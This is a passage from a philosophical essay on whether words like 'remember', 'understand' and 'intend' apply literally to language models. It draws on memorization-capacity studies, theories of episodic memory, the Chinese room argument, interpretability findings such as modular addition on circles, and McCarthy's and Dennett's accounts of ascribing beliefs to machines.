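The researchers therefore trained small models on random sequences, which contain no rules to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write down a sequence with the model's help. The better the model predicts the sequence, the fewer bits it takes, and the saving measures what the model has memorized:

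bits memorized = 704 − log₂(1 / P(sequence))

For instance, if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the sequence takes only 64 bits to encode, and the model has memorized the other 640.

As the researchers added sequences, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights.) For a model with a billion parameters, this gives:

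3.6 × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 8 = 450,000,000 bytes = 450 megabytes

This is an extrapolation, because the models in this experiment had at most 20 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model's weights would take up 2,000 megabytes, so the memorized data would be less than a quarter of that size. Using 32 bits per parameter doubled the size of the weights but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

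Newer measurements show that the figure depends on what the model has to store. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter, or 100 megabytes for a billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits for invented facts. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, even after 100 passes through the data.

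*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, small sets of extra weights that engineers add to a finished model. The adapters stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, which is a lower bound on their capacity. One adapter trained on a very large set of random sequences got better at predicting random sequences in general. The number of bits needed to encode a sequence it had never processed fell from 1,068 to about 840. But every training sequence still needed at least 704 bits, so the adapter's measured memory was zero. It had learned what the data were like without memorizing any particular sequence.

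All these capacities are small compared with the amount of training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorize about one bit for every 520 tokens, so it can't have kept most of that text word for word.

### Text that a model can recite

Some texts are exceptions. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about a model's weights, from extraction, which is a fact about its output. A model may therefore have memorized a passage that nobody has extracted. A match normally counts as extraction only if it is exact or nearly exact and at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) long. Cooper and colleagues extracted a whole *Harry Potter* book of more than 300 pages, almost word for word, from Meta's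 Llama 3.1 70B.

The minimum length is meant to rule out coincidence. Cooper criticizes the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* for counting matches as short as five words when it reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. A model could easily produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorized any book that contains it. If a chatbot repeats the first sentence of *Harry Potter* because the user has just typed it, that isn't evidence of memorization either.

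Morris and colleagues found that even some longer matches don't come from memorization. They trained models on real 64-token passages, with duplicates removed, and then gave them the first half of a passage to complete. With enough training text, the models completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never processed, so general skill with language explained these successes. That skill can't explain reproducing a whole novel, and *Harry Potter*, unlike these passages, was probably in the training text many times.

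### Facts and events

Storing information is not obviously the same as remembering it. Psychologists, following Endel Tulving, distinguish semantic memory, for facts, from episodic memory, for events a person has lived through. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* (2017), someone remembers that Budapest is the capital of Hungary and also remembers speaking at a conference there. People can also have semantic memories of events in their own lives. Someone may remember a childhood visit to a tower only because their parents told them about it.

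The facts in a model's weights are most like semantic memories. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can recall many facts without consulting documents. A model can also use the same fact to answer a quiz question, correct an essay or plan a trip, so it meets a functional definition of memory that the thermostat fails.

One objection to saying that a model has semantic memory is that psychologists usually define it as holding content that a person could bring to consciousness. If this is essential, we would first have to show that the model is conscious. But psychologists mainly use the requirement to separate facts from skills, such as riding a bicycle. They normally test for it by asking people what they remember, and a model passes that test.

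Another objection follows from *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025), which argues that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack them. If so, a model that outputs "Budapest" hasn't stated a fact, and it is doubtful whether it remembers one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that readers can gain knowledge from these outputs, so even on their view a model could hold facts in roughly the way an atlas does.

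Episodic memory raises more difficulties. Tulving first defined it by its content: what happened, where and when. Some researchers still use this definition for animals and call the ability "episodic-like", to avoid claiming that a jay relives the moment when it hid a nut. The context window largely meets this standard, since it contains the conversation in order. *Memory, Consciousness and Large Language Model* (2024) even holds that the input context plays the role of episodic memory "perfectly".

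Some experimental evidence supports the comparison. People find it easier to say which of two events came first when the events were further apart. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found the same effect in language models.

"Perfectly" is still too strong, because Tulving later defined episodic memory by the feeling of travelling back in time and reliving an event. A system can have the text of a conversation, but that is no evidence that it has this feeling. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about systems that save records of past interactions, and suggests that the difference between having a record and reliving an event can affect behaviour. In a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task, some patients with brain damage know which choices are bad but keep making them, because they lack the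 warning feeling that other people get. Similarly, a chatbot with a note that a joke upset the user might report this correctly and still tell the joke again.

Philosophers disagree about whether episodic memory requires the feeling of reliving the past. A patient known as RB could retrieve information about his past but had no sense that the memories were his own. The psychologist Stanley Klein concludes that RB was not really remembering, while the philosopher Kourken Michaelian uses such cases to argue that the feeling isn't necessary. If Michaelian is right, reliving is human-specific content we can remove from the concept of remembering. Boyle and Blomkvist (2024), in *Elements of episodic memory*, find that AI systems modelled on episodic memory share some of its key features and seem to benefit from them, for instance by learning quickly.

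Most saved notes record facts, such as "Allergic to nuts", rather than events in the chatbot's past, such as "On 3 March the user said she was allergic to nuts". Even a list of such events would not amount to autobiographical memory, which covers whole periods of a life and its overall course. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts that external storage gives a model some continuity but holds that a log "is not yet autobiographical memory".

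### A trace of one's own past

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed the best-known theory of remembering events in 1966. Michaelian and Robins, in *Beyond the causal theory?*, set out its three conditions. A person remembers an event if and only if:

1. The person now represents the event.
2. The person experienced the event when it happened.
3. The experience caused the present representation through a memory trace, a state that the experience left in the person.

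Michaelian and Robins illustrate the third condition with a man called Roger, who sees a magic show and then loses all memory of his past in an accident. If he invents a story that happens to match the show, he isn't remembering it, because his experience of the show didn't cause the story. Now suppose he told his friend Lane about the show before the accident, and Lane tells him about it afterwards. Roger's experience is now a cause of what he says, but only through Lane, so he has relearned what happened and still doesn't remember it.

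A chatbot with saved notes works much like Roger and Lane. In March, the model processes the woman's message and the program saves a note. In June, the model has nothing from that conversation until the program puts the note in its context window. So on the causal theory, the model relearns about the allergy every time. But if the system is the whole product, the note is inside it, like a trace. The note was there from March to June and contributed to the answer, so the product meets the third condition. If the company replaced the model and kept the notes, the product would still suggest a cake without nuts.

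In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of a man's memory if he always carries it and relies on it. The case for counting the database as part of what remembers seems at least as good, because the product's designers made the model and the database to work together. The second condition, that the product experienced the conversation, is harder to meet. It did if that only means taking in the messages as they arrived, but we have no evidence that it felt anything.

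The second condition also rules out most events that a model can describe from its weights. Neither a model nor a living historian can remember the Battle of Waterloo, because neither was there. But training did expose the model to text. When a model recites *Harry Potter*, its output comes from a lasting state that this exposure produced, which is close to what the third condition requires. Cooper's rules exclude much the same cases as Martin and Deutscher's. The minimum length excludes lucky matches like Roger's invented story, and the ban on text in the prompt excludes what someone has just told the model.

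A model may recite a passage without giving any sign that the passage is not new. In a similar case from Martin and Deutscher, a painter paints a scene that he believes he is imagining but actually saw as a child. On their theory, he is remembering it.

The weights could contain memory traces even though each parameter contributes to many different answers. Philosophers usually take Martin and Deutscher's theory to require that each event has its own trace and that this trace stores the content of the experience. According to Michaelian, Álvarez and Openshaw (2025), in *Is De Brigard a simulationist?*, no contemporary causal theorist accepts both requirements. Some accept the first, but others reject it. Many philosophers now think that each experience changes connections that many memories share, an idea that came partly from research on artificial neural networks.

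A trace also limits how much a system remembers. In *Memory*, Deutscher (2017) describes the view that we remember an event only to the extent that we retain something with the same structure as some aspect of it. If the woman mentioned her allergy while planning a party, but the note contains only "allergic to nuts", the product doesn't remember the party, and any mention the model makes of one is a guess.

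### Remembering as reliable imagining

People also fill gaps. After looking at part of a scene, they often remember seeing more of it than they did. Michaelian's 2016 simulation theory builds on such findings. It holds that remembering is imagining an event from one's past by a reliable process, and that the event need not have caused the present representation. Roger's lucky story still doesn't count as remembering, because the accident left his imagination unreliable.

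Reliability is a demanding condition for language models, even though this theory may seem to suit them because they compose each answer afresh. If the woman turns off saved notes and asks in June what she said in March, the model might guess that she mentioned a nut allergy. The same guess would be wrong for most users, so the model isn't remembering even if it guesses right. With the note, it can reliably report the allergy. Researchers could check how reliable its other details are by comparing many such answers with the original conversations.

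Critics object that no process could reliably get particular past events right without information from those events. The chatbot illustrates their point, since it can't answer once the note is deleted. *Are episodic memory and episodic simulation different in kind?* (2025) argues that memory relies on traces in a way that simulation does not. Michaelian's theory would also require a model to imagine the conversation, and it isn't clear that composing an accurate sentence about it counts as imagining it.

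### The verdicts

In this table, "if exposed" means the answer is yes only if taking in a text counts as experiencing it. "If imagined" means the answer is yes only if composing an accurate account counts as imagining, and only where such accounts are reliable.

| | Formal definition | Semantic memory | Episodic memory | Causal theory | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the weights | Yes, if the history includes training | Yes | No | No, for the events described | No, because they are not the model's own past |
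| Text in the context window | Yes for the conversation, no for the weights alone | Yes, for facts in the text | Only as what, where and when | If exposed, for the conversation | If imagined |
| Saved notes | Yes for the product, no for the weights alone | Yes, for the product | Only if they record events, and without evidence of reliving | If exposed, for the product; the model relearns | If imagined, for past conversations |
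| Recited text | Yes, if the history includes training | Doubtful, since reciting is more like a habit | No | If exposed, for the text only | No, because reciting a text is not imagining an event |

All the verdicts under the formal definition can be read without metaphor, because the definition is technical. So can "The model has memorized this passage", because researchers have given "memorized" a technical sense and a test.

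"The model remembers that Budapest is the capital of Hungary" and "The chatbot remembers that I'm allergic to nuts" are probably literal too. When we say a waiter remembers a customer's allergy, we usually mean he learned of it, has retained it and can use it when she orders. He needn't recall the evening when she told him. The chatbot meets the same conditions if "the chatbot" means the whole product. Anyone who thinks remembering a fact requires consciousness or meaningful speech will disagree.

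"The chatbot remembers our conversation in March" is less certain. It is literally true if remembering an event requires only a record that the event produced and the system can use. If the woman also means that the chatbot relives the conversation or looks back on it fondly, she is either speaking metaphorically or making a claim she has no evidence for.

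## Worked case: understanding

People who look for understanding in a machine are often looking for different things, and unlike a stored fact, understanding has no particular location there. A woman who understands the tides, for example, can explain that high tide comes about 50 minutes later each day because the moon has moved on in its orbit. She can also work out roughly what would happen if the moon were twice as far away. When she says "tide", she is talking about real water, which she has seen. She is also conscious, so there is something it is like for her to think about tides. Each of these facts corresponds to an account of what understanding requires.

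### Four requirements

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, starts from the view that understanding is a grasp of connections. A tide table lists the times of high water, but the woman connects them with the moon. Teachers judge pupils' understanding in a similar way, by asking them why something is so and giving them unfamiliar cases.

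Others hold that understanding requires an inner model of the subject. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and can use it to try out an action before taking it. *Agentic Large Language Models* distinguishes two senses in which a language model might have such a model. In the weak sense, researchers can read the state of some part of the world from the program's internal activity. In the strong sense, this information must also form a consistent whole, affect what the program does and work in new situations.

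Understanding also requires a connection between words and the things they refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without this connection to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more words.

Finally, understanding may require conscious experience, in the sense that only a conscious being can understand anything, whatever it feels at the time. The required experience can't just be a feeling of insight, because a student can have that feeling and be wrong, and people normally add 2 and 3 without it.

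### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that running a program isn't enough for understanding is a story the philosopher John Searle told in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters. The answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules would have nothing the man lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

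According to the systems reply, if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, book and notes, not the man alone. The man does the job of a computer's processor, and nobody thinks the processor understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Defenders of the reply deny that this settles the matter. If someone asks the man in English whether he likes fish, he may say yes, while the rules produce a Chinese answer that means no, and he won't notice the conflict. His honest report that he understands no Chinese may therefore be poor evidence about whether following the memorized rules produces understanding.

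The story also leaves out how much work the man would have to do. A language model with a billion parameters does about two billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one operation per second, without sleep, the man would need about 63 years to produce a single token. That is a reason to distrust judgments about whether the system understands when they rest on imagining it, though it doesn't show that the system does understand.

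According to the robot reply, Searle is right that symbols alone are not enough, but a computer could understand if it were in a robot whose cameras and arms connected the word for rice with rice. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach the man as more symbols, and that he could move the robot's arms without knowing it.

Whether the argument works depends on what understanding requires. If it requires a grasp of connections or an inner model, the story doesn't contain enough information to settle the question, because Searle says what the rule book achieves but not how. The book might list a reply to every possible conversation, using no general principles, or it might work out replies from facts about rice, families and weather, perhaps using many. If understanding requires contact with things, the argument succeeds against the sealed room but needs further support against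 the robot. The story is most persuasive if understanding requires consciousness, because readers imagine being the man and find no experience of understanding. But the systems reply attributes understanding to the whole system rather than to the man, so imagining his experience doesn't address it.

### From form to meaning

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. By form they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

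(expression, what a speaker uses it to communicate)

To understand an expression is to work out what the speaker is using it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A program trained only on form receives the expressions without what they were used to communicate, so it has nothing from which to learn how the two are related.

They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually takes one person's place. It manages small talk but fails when the other islander needs help fighting off a bear, because it has never come across the things the words refer to.

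The story now looks wrong as a prediction about language models. Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears, since its training text contains far more about them than two islanders' small talk would. Bender and Koller could reply that the model is only rearranging the advice of people who knew about bears, but that leaves open what the model lacks if its advice is good.

One answer is that a model trained only on text lacks nothing that meaning requires. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning largely from its relations to other concepts. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though nobody has encountered one. A model could learn relations between concepts from text, which is full of evidence about them. Millière and Buckner point out that the philosopher Ned Block, who developed this kind of theory, also required links to perception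 and action. It is also unclear whether statistical relations between tokens are the right kind of relation.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen instead argue that a model can inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. They draw on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who observed that people can refer to someone they are badly wrong about. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic. Even if someone else discovered the axioms first, these people still refer to Peano when they use his name, because their use of it goes back through other speakers to him.

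Some critics object that passing on a name requires an intention to use it as others do, while defenders such as Jessica Pepp hold that mechanical repetition can be enough. But even if the defenders are right, this reply does little to show that models understand, because a speaker can refer to something while understanding almost nothing about it, as in Kripke's examples. A model's word "bear" might likewise refer to bears even if the model understands almost nothing about them.

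Ellie Pavlick proposes to settle the question by examining what models learn. Models trained only on text represent colour words in an arrangement similar to the one people perceive among the colours. After seeing just a few examples of direction words in a grid written as text, GPT-3, an early language model, could use other direction words correctly. It could still do so when researchers rotated the grid, but not when they scrambled which words went with which directions. Text evidently contains a good deal of information about the world's structure.

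In a test that Keller and Eisenmann describe, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what someone who finds it will believe is inside. GPT-3.5 could solve the usual version but often went wrong when the bag was transparent. Other researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the text stated that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. Apparently, the models could work out what someone would believe but had failed to connect "transparent" with seeing.

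### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding: conceptual, state-of-the-world and principled. They connect each tier with something researchers have found inside language models, and describe the resulting attributions of understanding as non-metaphorical. Elsewhere, however, Queloz treats "understands" as a metaphor.

Conceptual understanding means recognizing one thing under many descriptions. Researchers found a pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The pattern appeared for pictures of the bridge and descriptions of it in several languages, and its strongest activity occurred only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention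 tested whether the pattern affects the model's answers, since a pattern could carry information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner explain that, besides carrying information, a representation must affect what the system does and be capable of being wrong.

State-of-the-world understanding means keeping track of how things are. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being shown a board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves, even in games with an opening that researchers had left out of its training. Simple classifiers could read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When the researchers altered a disc in this internal representation of the board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered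 board.

Principled understanding means grasping a rule that unites many facts. The clearest example comes from a network that does nothing but arithmetic.

### Adding on a circle

On a clock face, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way with a circle of 113 numbers, from 0 to 112. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on about 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

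The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others, like a pupil who had memorized a list of answers. After around 10,000 passes through the training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right. The researchers disabled different parts of the network at different points in training and found that a general method had been forming while the memorized answers were still there. Training included a penalty for large weights, which gradually removed the memorized answers. The test scores rose mainly during this last phase, so the network contained the general method before it did well on the other sums.

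The method turns numbers into angles. A full circle stands for 113, so each step of 1 is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.186°. To add 55 and 71:

55 becomes 55 × 3.186° ≈ 175.2°

71 becomes 71 × 3.186° ≈ 226.2°

175.2° + 226.2° = 401.4°, which is a full turn and 41.4°

41.4° ÷ 3.186° ≈ 13

Ordinary addition gives 126, and 126 − 113 is also 13. The circle makes the subtraction unnecessary, because a full turn leads back to the start.

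The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give a point's horizontal and vertical position on the circle. It combines them by two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 55 and 71, the first rule gives (−0.9965 × −0.6922) − (0.0833 × −0.7217) ≈ 0.75. The second gives (0.0833 × −0.6922) + (−0.9965 × −0.7217) ≈ 0.66. These are the cosine and sine of 41.4°.

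The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score almost as much. The network therefore repeats the calculation on five circles, on which the numbers turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. Two circles are enough to show why this helps (the speeds here are only an illustration):

| Possible answer | Score on the slow circle | Score at 40 times the speed | Total |
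|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 1.58 |

On the fast circle, 12 is separate from 13, but 30 is almost at the same point as 13. The numbers 13 and 30 are far apart on the slow circle. Only 13 gets the full score on both circles.

Beckmann and Queloz hold that this network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why something is so. It replaces thousands of separate facts with one principle, the principle is correct, and the network applies it to new cases.

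A machine that William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed in the 1870s makes this less convincing. It predicted tides by adding up the motions of wheels turning at different speeds. It was compact, it worked for dates that nobody had tried, and the wheels produced the answer, but few people would say that it understood the tides. The network found its method in training, whereas Thomson built his into the machine. This can't be the whole difference, because a pupil can understand a method that she learned from a teacher. The pupil can also switch to a circle of 112 numbers or explain why a circle suits the problem. Neither machine can do either, so if the network understands anything, its understanding is very narrow.

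### Shortcuts side by side

Large language models can do much more, but what they learn is less tidy. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 uses several partial methods at once. One estimates the answer as near 92, while others compute that it ends in 5, or in 95. Together they give 95. Beckmann and Queloz call such a system a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare its output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone.

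Using several partial methods need not count against understanding. People also estimate a sum and check its last digit, and if the estimate is good enough, the two together determine the answer to any addition. The mixture is more worrying when a poor method can overrule a good one. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the sentences were. People make the same mistake, though they can learn to notice and correct it.

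A system can also perform well while its inner model is incoherent. One group trained a model on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and it predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When they reconstructed the street map that its predictions implied, they found impossible streets and flyovers, and its performance collapsed when they introduced unlikely but valid detours. The same study found that an Othello model trained on random games passed tests of coherence, while one trained on championship games did not. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that this is because random games cover many more positions than sensible play, which, like sensible taxi routes, covers only some of the possibilities.

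Some of the best-known failures come from older models. GPT-4, from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. Later models that write out their reasoning do much better, though their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is.

### New proofs and simple questions

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's language model. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. People had already solved hundreds of other long-open problems with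 AI since September, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

Memorization can't explain these results, because there were no answers to memorize. Trial and error alone can't explain them either, because a proof checker rejects false steps but there are far too many possible sequences of true steps to try them all. Something has to pick out the promising ones. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told the newspaper that an earlier AI proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, mostly used ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Combining familiar ideas successfully is much of what people mean by seeing connections.

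Some of the credit belongs to people. In a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz says that Alpöge seems to have had a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Alpöge himself says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". If so, human guidance explains which ideas Claude explored better than it explains the last part of the work.

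Nobody yet understands the whole proof. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to give people insight and that this one does not. Their argument is about what mathematicians should want from a proof and leaves open what the machine understands.

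Someone who understands why a theorem is true can usually pick out the main idea, explain it briefly and use it elsewhere, so these abilities offer a further test of understanding. The length of the Riemann proof is poor evidence that Claude could not do this, because *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted to making it long partly as a joke. A short explanation from Claude that helped mathematicians prove something new would be better evidence of understanding than another million lines of correct code.

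Four days after the Riemann proof, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) published *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and related questions.

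This fall is less dramatic than it looks. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The five models also succeeded at least once in every group, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. The researchers built the groups from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the test was harder than a random selection of easy questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that models had improved significantly on it over the previous six months.

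The errors still matter to anyone who relies on a model. Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers concerned visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text. A person with blurred vision may miscount mugs and still understand counting. Similarly, these errors are evidence about what models take in from pictures, but much weaker evidence about how well they understand numbers.

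### Where "understands" is literally true

If understanding is a grasp of connections, the best models literally understand a good deal of mathematics. They handle new cases, combine ideas in ways that nobody had tried, and produce results that a computer can check. The evidence about models' internal workings comes mostly from small or older models, while the most impressive results come from newer ones. But that gap is a weak reason to deny that the newer models understand, since we credit mathematicians with understanding without examining their neurons.

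If understanding requires an inner model in the strong sense, whether a model understands varies more from subject to subject. The Othello model trained on random games qualifies, at least for most of a game, and the taxi model does not. Researchers can't tell from a high score which of the two a new model resembles, so they have to test it with detours or look inside it.

Whether a model meets the requirement of contact depends on the word. In mathematics the requirement hardly separates models from people, since people have no physical contact with numbers either. A model trained only on text has contact with bears only through the people who wrote about them, and Bender and Koller and their critics disagree about whether that is enough. Many current systems also process images or act on computers. A program that deletes a file and then can't open it has dealt with what "file" and "delete"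 refer to, although it learns the result mostly as more text. On this account, such a program may well understand "delete" without understanding "thirsty".

Evidence of these kinds can't show whether a model meets the requirement of consciousness. Searle says the room in his story understands nothing even though its answers are perfect, and he would say the same of any program, whatever its inner workings. So neither the Riemann proof nor the miscounted mugs are evidence for or against his view. Anyone who thinks understanding requires consciousness needs a theory of which things are conscious, and has no reason to expect a machine without understanding to make mistakes.

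The word "understands" doesn't by itself settle whether consciousness is required, but people stop applying it to someone who can't handle a new case. By that standard, whether a model understands depends as much on the subject as on the model. "The model understands number theory" may now be a safer claim than "The model understands this photograph", although most people would find the photograph much easier to understand.

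## Worked case: intention, and speaking as if

A woman asks an AI agent to book her the cheapest train to Leeds. The first booking site fails to load, and a friend watching the screen says, "It's trying to get you a ticket, so it will go to another site." The friend ascribes an intention to the program, without having found one there, to predict what it will do next. People mostly use intention words for this purpose. If a chatbot remembers an allergy, we can look for the stored note, but nobody knows where to look for an intention. As-if uses therefore matter more for intention than for memory or understanding.

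They also carry more risk, because someone who hears that a program intended to delete a file may blame the program, or expect it to delete another. Intending is also more than wanting. A man may want both to work on his novel tonight and to sleep, but he has to settle on writing before he intends to write.

### McCarthy's rules

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", set out rules for such talk in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief or an intention to a machine when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He ascribes mental qualities one at a time, and refuses to answer critics who say a machine can't have one quality unless it also has another.

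For beliefs, he starts with a list that pairs each state of the machine with the sentences it believes in that state. Anyone can write such a list, so he gives rules for criticizing it as a whole. These are the main ones:

- The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include the obvious consequences of one another.
- They should change in a reasonable way, for example because of something the machine observes.
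- The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If it makes statements, they should be among its beliefs, unless we also ascribe to it the aim of lying.
- If two lists explain the machine's behaviour equally well, we should prefer the one with fewer beliefs.

The last rule ensures that stones have no beliefs, but thermostats do have some. McCarthy's example works like the thermostat with two thresholds, at 19 and 21 degrees. Below 19 it believes the room is too cold, above 21 too hot, and in between OK. Its goal is for the room to be OK. It has no beliefs about the Battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on. Its one bit of memory depends on whether it last turned the heating on or off, but ascribing a belief about this to the thermostat would explain nothing more about what it does.

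Searle considered this the best example of an exaggerated claim about computers. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what his thermostat believed and getting the same three beliefs in reply. McCarthy admitted that he had included thermostats partly to provoke, and that people can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. McCarthy (1983) compared leaving out such easy cases to starting the number system at two because nobody needs numbers to count nothing or a single thing. This is a good reason for a theory of belief to cover thermostats, but it doesn't show that the theory is about what people ordinarily call belief.

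The ascriptions were more useful when McCarthy's house became too hot upstairs. Perhaps the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or perhaps the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. In fact, a valve had stuck, so a controller had "tried" to turn off the hot water and "couldn't". The first two descriptions were false, but each of the three suggested a different place for the plumber to look.

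McCarthy decided that a machine should meet more than one condition before we say that it intends an action. One condition is that it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He was tempted to treat this as sufficient, but he seems right to have required more. A man who paces while he thinks may know that he will wear out the carpet, and that he could sit down instead, without intending to wear it out.

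His account of deliberate action is more helpful. An output is a deliberate action if it would have been different had the machine's intentions been different. To judge this, we need a theory that lets us change one thing and hold the others fixed. Suppose that in some theory a quantity *u* depends on three others:

u = f(x, y, z), where f(1, 1, 1) = 3 and f(2, 1, 1) = 5

If all three are now 1, it is true in the theory that *u* would have been 5 if *x* had been 2, though in the world changing *x* might also have changed *y*. McCarthy thinks we rely on such theories all the time. Because they share a theory of skiing, two ski instructors can agree that a pupil would not have fallen if he had bent his knees, without imagining everything else about a world in which he bent them.

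### Dennett's intentional stance

McCarthy gave rules for when a belief is a good one to ascribe. The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further and argued that there is nothing more to having one. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer meant it to, which is how we know when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

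A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. A player who treats a chess program as wanting to win can ignore the rest without knowing anything about its code. Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail by this method is a believer in the fullest sense. He sees no point in separating systems that really have beliefs from those that are merely useful to treat as if they did. On his view, an as-if use of a mental word is also literally true if it predicts behaviour well enough.

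One objection is that this makes everything a believer. We could explain why a lectern stays put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to remain there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would stay put and invented the belief and desire to fit, so they don't help us predict anything new.

Another objection is that beliefs would then exist only for observers who need them. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth, for example, would never need to treat us as rational. Dennett answers that they would still miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, the Martians could predict each movement of his fingers. But he could have ordered the shares with countless other movements that would have had the same effect on the market, and only someone who thinks of these movements as ways of placing an order can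 see what they have in common. We choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact.

Dennett also explains why a thermostat is a poor example of a believer. If we attached the same mechanism to a water tank, its "belief" that the room is too cold would become a belief that the tank is too empty. Now suppose we give the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear for complaints, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more we add, the fewer other jobs it could do, and the more definitely its states are about heat and this room. According to Dennett, there is no point at which real belief suddenly begins.

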